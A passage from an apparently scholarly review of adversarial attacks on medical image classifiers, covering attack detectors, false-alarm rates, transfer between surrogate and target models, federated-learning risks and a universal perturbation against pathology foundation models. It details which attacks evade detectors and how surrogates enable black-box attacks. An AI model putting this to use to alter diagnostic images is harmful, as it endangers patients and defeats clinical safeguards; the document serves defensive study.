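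Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can recognise wholly artificial pathology images (*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*). They were concerned with fraud in scientific papers, so they did not attack a diagnostic model. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on either three or 15 real images of stained mouse kidney tissue. In an online survey, 816 students judged eight real and eight artificial images.

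Students who had worked with tissue images before correctly identified images as real or artificial 69% of the time, and those who had not did so 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Ten of the 526 experienced students classified every image correctly. Artificial images generated from three examples were easier to recognise than real ones, but those generated from 15 examples were harder. Fifteen images is a very small training set, so a forger who used more could probably make artificial images that are even harder to recognise.

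The "experts" in the title were mainly undergraduates, and Hartung and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists might perform better. The five radiologists in the mammogram study labelled an average of 64% of the images correctly before training, close to the students' 69%. These similar scores don't show that forged tissue and forged mammograms are equally convincing, because the studies differed in their generators, their readers and the extent of the forgery.

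More time did not make readers more accurate in either study. The students took a median of 7.0 seconds on correct answers and 7.7 seconds on wrong ones, and the two radiologists who spent the longest on the mammograms were among the least accurate. The students saw each piece of tissue in isolation, whereas an attacker who altered part of a patient's digital slide would have to match the surrounding tissue at every magnification. A suspicious pathologist could also still check the original glass slide.

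## Whether software can detect the change

Software can detect changes too small for a clinician to see. A perturbation that changes a model's answer must also change its internal activations, and a detector can look for signs of this. Some published detectors separate attacked X-rays from clean ones almost perfectly. But most of those tests used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, and very few used pathology images.

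### How a detector works

A detector scores each image and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors compute the score from the model's internal features. The features of a clean X-ray usually lie close to those of training images in the same class. An attack pushes the features towards another class, and they may end up where few real images lie.

Other detectors measure the model's uncertainty. They run the model several times with different neurons switched off at random and flag the image if the results disagree strongly. Stability detectors alter the image slightly, for example by adding random noise, and check whether the prediction changes. Researchers can also train a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones.

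A detector trained on examples of attacks may miss other kinds. Some detectors avoid this by learning only from clean images. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, cite one for chest X-rays that fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the features. A common score for such a detector is the Mahalanobis distance:

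$$D(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, μ is the average of f(x) over clean images, and Σ describes how the features vary together. An unusual combination of features gives a high score, whether the cause is an attack or an unfamiliar scanner.

### The detectors of Ma and colleagues

Ma and colleagues tested detectors on the models of retinas, chest X-rays and skin lesions that they had attacked:

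1. They divided the test images into two parts. For X-rays, 6,706 images served to train the detector and 1,677 to test it.
2. They ran FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW on the correctly classified images in both parts.
3. They passed clean and attacked images through the original model and recorded its features.
4. They trained a simple classifier to separate clean from attacked images by their features, then measured its AUC on the second part.

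The AUC here measures how well a detector ranks attacked images above clean ones. Ma and colleagues compared four kinds of features. "Deep features" are the outputs of a layer of 128 neurons near the end of the network, and "quantised features" are the same outputs in coarse steps. Kernel density measures how closely training images of the same class surround an image:

$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

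X_k is the set of training images in class k, z(x) holds the features of x, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A low density suggests that x may have been altered.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances r₁ to rₙ from an image to its n nearest neighbours:

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

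Neighbour distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of about 1.7, while 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give about 26. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away, which is more typical of attacked images. The table shows the AUC of each detector.

| Images | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Kernel density | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retina | LID | 0.942 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
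| Retina | Deep features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retina | Quantised features | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-ray | LID | 0.784 | 0.969 | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| Chest X-ray | Deep features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-ray | Quantised features | 0.876 | 0.964 | 0.921 | 0.992 |
| Skin | Kernel density | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
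| Skin | LID | 0.648 | 0.954 | 0.927 | 0.959 |
| Skin | Deep features | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Skin | Quantised features | 0.865 | 0.893 | 0.955 | 0.939 |

The abstract's claim that simple detectors reach an AUC above 0.98 holds for kernel density and deep features, but not for the other two.

The near-perfect X-ray results may have come from flagging every image that the model classified as pneumothorax. The model barely distinguished its two classes and probably classified almost every clean image as normal, so most attacked images would have been classified as pneumothorax. In a hospital, a detector that worked this way would also flag patients whose pneumothorax the model had correctly found. A fairer test would use equal numbers of clean images from each predicted class.

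### Why the attacked images stood apart

Ma and colleagues plotted the deep features in two dimensions and found that clean and attacked images formed almost separate groups. They attribute this to the simple features the network learns from medical images. Clean medical images activate only a small area of the network's internal maps, so even a slight distortion elsewhere stands out, whereas photographs activate a large area, which hides the same distortion.

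They also mapped which parts of each image most influenced the prediction. In an attacked photograph of a cat, the area of strongest influence moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In attacked medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

These maps are a few selected examples, and none comes from a pathology image. Tissue tiles are full of nuclei, so their clean features might activate over a larger area and hide more distortion, as those of photographs do. Nobody appears to have tested this by running the same detectors on X-rays and tissue.

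### Easy to attack does not mean easy to detect

Ma and colleagues claim that attacks on medical images are both easier to carry out and easier to detect than attacks on photographs. For detection, they compare their results with earlier experiments in which similar detectors often scored below 0.80 on photographs under some attacks. Even if both claims are true, easier attacks do not imply easier detection. An attacker can fool a fragile model with a smaller perturbation, which could be harder to detect.

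Joel and colleagues found that attacks on different medical imaging models can be about equally effective but not equally easy to detect. They trained five detectors on BIM attacks against VGG16 models for lung CT, mammography and brain MRI. PGD at an ε of 0.004 reversed nearly every answer from all three models. The next table shows the percentage of images in that test that each detector correctly labelled as clean or attacked. Guessing would give about 50%.

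| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| DenseNet | 99.7 | 99.9 | 80.5 |
| Logistic regression on deep features | 94.1 | 75.6 | 93.9 |
| Support vector machine on deep features | 92.6 | 74.4 | 83.9 |
| Random forest on deep features | 90.6 | 67.1 | 86.9 |

Attacks on mammograms were easier to detect than attacks on MRI with the two networks, but harder with the three simpler classifiers. Which image type is easier to protect therefore depends on the detector.

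All the detectors did worse when ε was smaller, although smaller perturbations also changed fewer of the model's answers. Training the detectors on smaller perturbations helped up to a point, but when the perturbations were very small, the detectors could no longer learn to distinguish altered images from unaltered ones. The scale of ε is uncertain here, so these results don't show whether white-box attacks of less than one grey level can both fool the model and escape detection.

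A detector with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. The support vector machine scored the same 84.1% on MRI under all three attacks at an ε of 0.008. If it caught every attacked image, all its errors were false alarms, and it flagged about 32% of the clean images.

### Adding noise and watching the prediction

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, use a stability detector that needs no training. The software adds random noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in the prediction. It raises an alarm if the prediction moves towards the other class by more than

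$$\theta = 2 \cdot \text{std}(t)$$

where t is the change that the same noise causes on clean images. The noise had a standard deviation of 3% of the pixel range, or about 7.7 grey levels. FGSM, BIM and PGD used budgets of 0.1% to 1%, and a fourth attack, DeepFool, searched for the smallest change that would alter the answer.

The detector caught an average of 95.9% of attacks on chest X-rays, 96.7% on brain MRI and 91.9% on retinal photographs across three model designs and the four attack methods. It wrongly flagged 3.4%, 2.1% and 3.7% of clean images, respectively. The retinal photographs were the only colour images and had the lowest detection rate, but the classifiers for them were also less accurate, so colour may not be the reason.

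These rates exclude attacks that failed to change the prediction. In a test on X-rays that included failed attacks, the detector caught 86.1% of attacks. Missing a failed attack matters less, because the diagnosis stays the same. A more serious limitation is that each attack stopped as soon as the prediction changed, so the attacked images had only just crossed the decision boundary, and a little noise can easily move them back.

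A similar check might work on pathology slides. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not test any slides, but weak random noise restored most slide predictions in the one-tile attacks of Liu and colleagues. Software could compare the prediction with and without that noise and flag a large difference. Checking eight noisy copies of a slide with 30,000 tiles would mean processing 240,000 extra tiles, whereas an X-ray would require eight extra images.

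### Unseen attacks, other hospitals and informed attackers

Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the others, and the AUC was 1.000 in every case. But they used the same images for training and testing, so every clean test image was also in the training data. The skin results suggest that this overlap raised the scores. The deep-feature detector scored 0.995 when it was trained and tested on PGD with separate images, but 1.000 when it was trained on FGSM and tested on PGD with the same images.

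Joel and colleagues kept the images separate, and their best detectors still recognised FGSM and PGD after training only on BIM. However, all three attacks follow the same gradient. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, conclude from earlier work that a single defence usually protects against only one type of attack.

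None of these medical experiments trained a detector at one hospital and tested it at another. A new scanner or patient group can change a model's features without any attack, so a detector may need a new threshold at each site.

Detectors have also failed against attackers who knew about them. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, describes an attack on retinal photographs that exposed the weakness of detectors based on internal features. Ashraf and colleagues report that the same approach worked on chest X-rays. Ma and colleagues relied on detectors of this kind but did not test them against attackers who knew about them. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that no attack can be adapted to their method, but they report no attempt to adapt one.

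*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that software can detect the change. It proves that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the attacked image for an image the detector accepts, then returns the underlying model's answer for it. The search must succeed because the clean image is within range. Any other accepted image is within ε of the clean one, so if the detector is robust, the model's answer for it is correct.

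The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof can be used to check published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Robust classifiers are hard to build, so those detectors probably do not withstand informed attackers.

Some recent tests on ordinary photographs are stricter than the medical ones. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on PGD and performed well on four other attacks. Training and testing used separate images, and the experiments also included an attack that takes the detector into account. In medicine, *Medical Aegis* (2021) used three attacks of this kind in tests that included retinal photographs.

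### Detectors for pathology

*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* reports one of the few tests of an attack detector on tissue images. The researchers trained two networks to separate clean tiles from tiles with a universal perturbation. The smaller network caught 99.66% of attacked tiles and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones, while the larger one caught 99.78% and wrongly flagged 0.48%.

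The main attack in that study used an ε of 20 grey levels, about 8% of the pixel range. This is more than 50 times the largest budget in the main experiments of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, if their scale runs from 0 to 1. A detector can also learn to recognise a fixed pattern, whereas PGD can produce a different pattern for every tile. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well software would detect small perturbations computed separately for each tile.

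Software could also detect a fixed pattern without a trained detector, by averaging all 30,000 tiles of a slide. The tissue would largely blur into a uniform colour, but a pattern in the same position in every tile would remain. If the grey level at a given pixel position had a standard deviation of 50 across tiles, and the tiles were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of only 50/√30,000, or about 0.3 levels, so a 20-level pattern would be obvious. Neighbouring tiles are not independent, so the real average would be noisier. This method is untested.

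*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches* (2022) comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of detection in radiology and pathology. It applies one detection measure to PathMNIST tissue tiles and OrganMNIST CT images, all 28 × 28 pixels. The comparison is limited because the tissue tiles are in colour and the CT images are in grey, and images this small lose the fine detail of clinical ones. The method tests images in batches, so it might miss a single attacked image among many clean ones. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested one detector on both radiology and pathology images.

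### Stain variation and false alarms

Nobody seems to have measured whether stain variation makes attack detectors raise more false alarms. Stain variation probably does affect detectors that flag unusual features, because many pathology models encode which laboratory prepared a slide. The tiles for the universal-attack detector came from a collection normalised to a common colour, so the detector's false-alarm rates may not hold for slides straight from a scanner.

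Attack detectors can also flag ordinary defects. *HistoART* (2025) is a tool that finds blur, tissue folds, air bubbles and pen marks so that software can discard those areas before diagnosis. Running such a tool first could prevent these false alarms, but an attack might also go unnoticed in an area that a laboratory expects to be faulty.

*The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) measures how much clean tissue a defect detector wrongly flags and how much each image's stain differs from that of the training slides. The same measurements on an attack detector would show whether false alarms increase as the stain difference grows. Radiology needs an equivalent test across scanners and settings.

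### Neighbouring tiles and neighbouring slices

An attack on one tile leaves the surrounding tiles unchanged. Adjacent tiles often contain similar tissue with the same stain, so software could flag a tile whose features differ sharply from its neighbours'. Comparing tiles within one slide would also avoid false alarms caused by colour differences between laboratories. This check is untested. Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues linked neighbouring tiles in a graph, but they used it to grade cancer rather than to find altered tiles.

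Tissue can change abruptly across a slide that no one has tampered with. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) notes that one slide can contain tumour, normal mucosa, connective tissue and fat. A small metastasis in a lymph node may fill a single tile and look nothing like its surroundings, so the check could flag the tile that matters most for the diagnosis.

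It might be better to cut the same area again with the tile grid shifted by half a tile. The tissue stays the same, so a large change in the prediction would be more suspicious than a difference between neighbouring tiles. Tiles that cross the edge of a tumour would still cause some false alarms. This check is also untested as a way to detect attacks.

Software can compare the slices of a CT or MRI scan in a similar way. Anatomy usually changes gradually from one slice to the next, so if a model reports cancer in one slice and nothing in the slices on either side, the result is worth checking. This should cause fewer false alarms than comparing tiles, except for very small findings, because a 4 mm nodule appears in only one or two slices when they are 2.5 mm apart.

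Comparing pixels between slices would be less useful, because ordinary CT noise is often 10 HU or more, far above the 0.6 HU of the smallest attacks. Slice comparison is also untested, because Joel and colleagues tested single cropped images rather than volumes. Comparing slices or neighbouring tiles would not reliably catch an attacker who altered the whole scan or slide consistently. A single chest X-ray has no neighbouring images to compare, though a side view could serve as a rougher comparison, as could the second view of a breast in mammography.

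### False alarms in practice

Attacks are probably rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose one image in 10,000 has been attacked, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of clean images. In a million images, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacked ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. About one in 106 of its 10,094 alarms would be real.

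The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. If an insurer had reason to think that one image in 100 was false, it could expect about half of the same detector's alarms to be correct. With Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's average rates of 94.8% detection and 3.0% false alarms, about one alarm in 317 would be real if one image in 10,000 were attacked.

An AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the false-alarm rate or the share of attacks caught at any one threshold. *MEAD* (2022), a method for evaluating detectors, reports the share of clean images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of attacks. *Medical Aegis* fixes the false-alarm rate at 10% and reports the share of attacks caught. If one image in 10,000 had been attacked, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct at that rate, even if the detector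 caught every attack.

The problem gets worse when the detector checks many parts of one examination. The table assumes that each part has a 1% false-alarm rate and that errors are independent.

| Clean examination | Parts checked | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| CT scan | 150 slices | 1.5 | 78% |
| Pathology slide | 30,000 tiles | 300 | Almost 100% |

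The detector would wrongly flag about 300 tiles on every clean slide. If an attacker altered one tile, the detector would probably flag it, but staff would have to find it among the false alarms. The networks that detected the universal perturbation would wrongly flag about 393 or 144 tiles per clean slide.

The false-alarm rate per tile would have to fall to about one in three million to keep the chance of any false alarm on a slide to 1%. Confirming such a low rate would take many millions of clean tiles, and a detector strict enough to achieve it would probably miss more attacks.

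A hospital could instead raise an alarm only when the number of flagged tiles is unusually high. If errors are independent, the count on a clean slide would typically be within about 17 of 300, so it would almost never exceed a limit of 400 by chance. An attacker who altered every tile would trigger about 28,500 flags. But it would take about 106 altered tiles to raise the expected count from 300 to 400, so the one-tile and eight-tile attacks of Liu and colleagues would go unnoticed.

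The count also depends on errors being independent between tiles, but a stain or a blurred scan affects many tiles at once. If an unfamiliar stain raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, a clean slide would have about 600 flagged tiles, as many as a slide with a familiar stain and about 320 attacked tiles.

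## Transfer between models of the same image type

Whether a perturbation computed on a surrogate model also fools the target depends largely on how alike the two models are. Models are alike when their developers use the same architecture, starting weights and training images, or build on the same foundation model.

### Why a perturbation carries over

An attack pushes an image across a model's decision boundary, which separates the images that get one answer from those that get another. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the boundaries of separately trained networks were, on average, closer to each other than to the images. Suppose that, in a given direction, an image lies 10 units from the surrogate's boundary and 12 from the target's. A push of 11 units that way would fool only the surrogate, but a push of 13 would fool both.

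The linear argument gives an idea of how similar the models have to be. If the surrogate has weights vᵢ and the target has weights wᵢ, a perturbation computed with FGSM on the surrogate shifts the target's score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i w_i\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i) = \varepsilon m n\,(2p-1)$$

The right-hand side assumes that all n target weights have magnitude m and that a share p of them have the same sign in both models. The factor 2p − 1 is the same as for a fixed pattern on many images, except that p now measures agreement between models. If p is 55%, barely above chance, the shift is a tenth of that from a white-box attack. On a greyscale image of 256 × 256 pixels, that is still about 26 times the typical effect of random noise with the same ε. To match the white-box attack, the attacker needs ten times the ε, for example 2.5 grey levels instead of 0.25.

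Mouton and colleagues showed that fragile patterns in medical images carry real information about the label, so two models trained separately for accuracy on the same task are likely to learn some of the same patterns.

### ImageNet pretraining

Many developers start with a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs instead of random weights. To test whether this helps an attacker, Bortsova and colleagues trained several copies of two CNN designs on X-rays and on lymph node tiles, starting some from pretrained weights and others from random ones. They trained the target and surrogate on the same images. The table shows the target's AUC at an ε of 0.02 (1% of the pixel range), averaged over FGSM and PGD. A lower AUC means stronger transfer.

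| Surrogate's design | Target's start | Surrogate's start | X-ray AUC | Tile AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.75 |
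| Different | Random | Random | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.59 | 0.75 |

When both X-ray models had the same design, pretraining both of them made attacks stronger, lowering the attacked AUC from 0.48 to 0.31, which is well below chance. On tiles, pretraining made attacks weaker, raising the AUC from 0.41 to 0.61. Both effects were consistent across designs and attack methods.

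Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained models keep some features learned from photographs, which brings their decision boundaries closer together. Identical starting weights could also make two models alike, but this cannot be the whole reason, because pretraining also helped attacks transfer between X-ray models with different architectures. They point out that transfer increased most where pretraining improved accuracy most. On retinal photographs, pretraining raised the AUC on unaltered images from 0.86 to 0.94 and lowered the AUC on attacked images from 0.44 to 0.00. The gain was smaller on X-rays, and there was none on tiles.

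That pattern comes from only three datasets, which also differ in image size, colour and number of classes. If tile models retain little from ImageNet pretraining, then pretraining should make no difference to transfer, so the explanation does not account for the reversal.

The pretrained X-ray models may also have been more fragile, which could explain part of the X-ray result. Attacks made with a surrogate that had a different design and random starting weights lowered the AUC of pretrained X-ray models by 0.19, but that of randomly started ones by only 0.11. A shared ImageNet start cannot explain this difference, because the surrogate was not pretrained on ImageNet. White-box attacks on the same targets would help to separate fragility from similarity to the surrogate, but the experiment covered only black-box attacks.

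### Different training images and designs

Bortsova and colleagues also divided each collection in half, with no patient in both halves. They trained the targets on one half and the surrogates on the same half, the other half, or a random 50% of the other half. Each full half contained about 43,000 X-rays or 147,000 tiles. All the models in the next table started from random weights.

| Surrogate's design | Surrogate's training images | X-ray AUC | Tile AUC |
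|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | Same as target | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Other half | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Part of the other half | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same as target | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other half | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Part of the other half | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate and target had the same design, training the surrogate on different images than the target raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.48 to 0.56 on X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 on tiles. This removed about 30% of the attack's effect on X-rays and 57% on tiles, so keeping the training data private protected the tile models more.

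For X-rays and tiles, changing the data added little protection once the designs differed. On tiles, changing the data alone raised the AUC by 0.26, changing the design alone raised it by 0.30, and changing both raised it by only 0.33. The paper's abstract, however, states that a different design further amplifies the effect of different data.

An attacker may need fewer images than the developer. Using half as many tiles made no clear difference to the surrogate, and using half as many X-rays weakened the attack slightly. However, both halves came from the same collection. An outsider would usually have images from other hospitals, with other scanners or stains, so transfer would probably be weaker.

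Inception-v3 was on average more vulnerable than DenseNet-121 on X-rays, but slightly less vulnerable on pathology tiles. Bortsova and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier study of 18 ImageNet models, in which attacks transferred mainly between models of related design.

### Small training sets

The effect of pretraining on tile models reversed when Bortsova and colleagues attacked targets trained on a tenth of the usual data, about 4,000 X-rays or 15,000 tiles. The surrogates were trained on much larger sets that shared no patients with the targets' training sets. The results below are for surrogates of the same design as the targets.

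| Start of both models | X-ray AUC, no attack | X-ray AUC, attacked | Tile AUC, no attack | Tile AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Attacks on randomly initialized models had hardly any effect. Pretrained tile models lost more performance than randomly initialized ones, although pretraining had slightly lowered their AUC on unaltered images. This contradicts the suggested link between transfer and the benefit of pretraining.

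The size of the training set may not explain the reversal, because the target and surrogate also had different training images here, whereas in the main pretraining experiment they had the same ones. Randomly initialized tile models of the same design were very easy to attack when trained on the same tiles, but much less vulnerable when trained on different tiles, even with full-sized training sets. A test of pretrained tile models with large but different training sets would settle the question, but the paper does not include one.

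The evidence therefore suggests that pretraining helps attacks transfer on both image types when the attacker lacks the developer's data, though only slightly on tiles. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to consider random starting weights, but only if performance does not suffer much. With 4,000 X-rays, switching to random weights lowered AUC by 0.05 even without an attack. The switch also does not protect against an attacker who obtains the model's weights, because poor transfer from a surrogate is little evidence of robustness to a white-box attack.

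### Hospitals that train a model together

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without exchanging images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data, and a central server averages the weights and sends the result back for another round. Because every hospital receives these weights, a dishonest one has an excellent surrogate model for crafting attacks.

In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (2023), Darzi, Dubost and colleagues simulated a network of three hospitals. They used a small CNN to find metastases in 2,150 lymph node tiles and the brain tumours glioma and meningioma in about 1,430 MRI images each. Each hospital in turn acted as the attacker, with 100 test images per task. Training also included differential privacy, which limits each hospital's update and adds random noise to hide information about individual patients.

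The table gives percentages. "Labels changed" is the average over all three hospitals after 20 or 40 steps of PGD. The error transfer rate is apparently the share of successful attacks on the attacker's own model that also fooled the other hospitals' models.

| Images | Accuracy without attack | Labels changed, 20 steps | Labels changed, 40 steps | Error transfer, FGSM | Error transfer, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
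| Lymph node tiles | 77.0 | 61.0 | 82.3 | 90.7 | 79.9 |
| Glioma MRI | 61.8 | 51.8 | 63.8 | 82.3 | 74.9 |
| Meningioma MRI | 84.1 | 27.5 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 83.7 |

Darzi and colleagues conclude that attacks were consistently more successful on pathology images than on MRI. The attacks did change more labels on pathology images, but the two MRI tasks, glioma and meningioma, differ from each other by more than glioma differs from pathology. Under PGD, errors also transferred more often on meningioma images than on pathology tiles. At most, these results show a difference between three tasks.

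Their success rate counts any change of label, including a wrong answer that becomes right. After 40 steps, the attack had changed 82% of the tile labels, but the model had been correct on only 77% of the test tiles. With two classes, some of the changes must have corrected wrong answers, unless the attacked sample was easier than the rest of the test set. Image size could also matter. A colour tile of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values, while an MRI image of 100 × 100 has 10,000 if the model reads one channel. Under the √d rule from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, an attack would have about 1.7 times as much effect on the tile as on the MRI image.

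On all three tasks, errors caused by FGSM transferred more often than errors caused by PGD. PGD's extra steps may fit the perturbation to quirks of the attacker's model. The transfer rate leaves out images on which FGSM failed to fool even the attacker's model, so a higher rate does not mean more successful attacks overall.

Differential privacy made attacks less successful on the other hospitals than on the attacker's own model, but Darzi and colleagues do not consider it a reliable defence. A companion paper, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), reports that an attacker can improve transfer by using gradients from earlier versions of the shared model. With a suitable starting point, a single-step attack could then outperform multi-step attacks with less computation. A hospital network therefore has to protect its old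 models as well as the current one.

### High success rates without a baseline

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah et al., 2026) reports a much larger comparison of transfer, with seven models, seven attacks and five budgets. Its four datasets included PathMNIST tissue tiles and CheXpert chest X-rays. Black-box attacks between ViTs succeeded on 91% to 93% of images on average, and attacks between CNNs on 72% to 82%, depending on the pair of models.

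These figures are probably weak evidence about transfer. Curl and colleagues used models pretrained on ImageNet and did not fine-tune them on the medical tasks. They do not explain how they matched the models' outputs to medical diagnoses, and they report no accuracy on unaltered images. Their success rate counts every image that a model misclassifies after the attack, including those it misclassified before. A model that guesses at random among nine tissue classes of equal size is wrong on 89% of images without any attack.

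The results are roughly what one would expect if most of the errors existed before the attacks. Raising the perturbation budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, increased black-box success on CNNs only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Almost all black-box attack methods had average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. White-box attacks did better, so the perturbations had some effect, but one cannot tell from the paper how much of the black-box success came from transfer.

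The exception was an attack that combined gradients from all the surrogates in a model family and reached 92.3% in the black-box setting. Every model in a family also served as a target, and the description implies that the combined attack included the target's own gradients. If so, it was partly a white-box attack.

Curl and colleagues concluded from the flat curves that attack success is almost unrelated to the size or visibility of the perturbation. But in the experiments of Bortsova and colleagues, where the models had learned the medical tasks, larger perturbation budgets usually did more damage. The X-ray and tile results should not be compared either. On CheXpert, the black-box rate was 52.8% between CNNs and 100% between ViTs, but either figure could mainly reflect how often the models were wrong before the attack. To measure transfer, the researchers would need to train the models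 first and count only the correct predictions that an attack reverses.

### One pattern against seven pathology models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, computed a single pattern that fooled several foundation models on tissue they had not used to compute it. The pattern p is as large as one tile, 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. It attacks the features f that a foundation model produces rather than a particular diagnosis:

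$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x+p)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x+p)\|}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the features before and after the attack. It is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The software lowers the average similarity over many tiles x, so the attacker doesn't need to know the labels or the hospital's classifier.

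Wang and colleagues optimised the pattern with a version of PGD on 900 tiles of colorectal tissue, which took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. They added two steps to improve transfer. At each update, they applied only a random half of the pattern, so that no part could depend on the rest. They also ignored the gradients that pass through the model's attention, because attention differs between models. Without these steps, the pattern did more damage to the model used to compute it and less to the others.

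The seven models, all ViTs, were UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini. Two come from Paige and three from Bioptimus, so the seven tests of transfer are not fully independent. The table shows accuracy in per cent with a pattern computed on UNI2-h. KimiaNet and CSCO are pathology CNNs that the researchers added to test a different design.

| Target model | Tissue | No attack | Attacked |
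|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Colorectal | 97.4 | 12.3 |
| Virchow2 | Colorectal | 97.2 | 25.5 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Colorectal | 96.4 | 48.7 |
| KimiaNet | Lung and colon (LC25000) | 92.8 | 46.9 |
| CSCO | Lung and colon (LC25000) | 83.1 | 20.0 |
| KimiaNet | Six tumour types (TCGA) | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| CSCO | Six tumour types (TCGA) | 51.0 | 11.6 |

The colorectal test has nine classes, so UNI2-h's accuracy fell to about chance. Wang and colleagues also computed a pattern on each of the other models and tested each pattern on all seven. Every pattern transferred to some extent. When they switched between several source models during optimisation, the pattern worked more evenly on unseen models but did less damage to each source model.

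The pattern also worked on tissue from other collections. On six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, it lowered the foundation models' accuracy by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points. The 2025 preprint *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* reported a drop of about 20% for the same collection, so the later figures suggest a stronger but much more variable effect.

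Random noise with the same limit had a negligible effect, but this control changed the images somewhat less than the attack did. The researchers drew the noise uniformly from −20 to 20 grey levels, which gives a typical change of about 11.5 levels, while many values in the adversarial pattern were at the limit of 20. Shuffling the adversarial pattern, as Bortsova and colleagues did, would have kept the total change the same.

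### What the models have in common

Wang and colleagues argue in their preprint that independently trained pathology models have converged on similar features, which an attacker can exploit. They add that their pattern contains small dark spots resembling cell nuclei. Nuclei are central to diagnosis, so all the models probably respond to them, and false nuclei could interfere with every model. The resemblance is suggestive, but the researchers did not test whether removing the spots weakens the attack.

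The pattern also has a visible grid that follows the 14-pixel squares into which the ViTs divide a tile. The attack transfers to KimiaNet and CSCO, which are CNNs and do not divide images this way, so it does not depend entirely on the grid.

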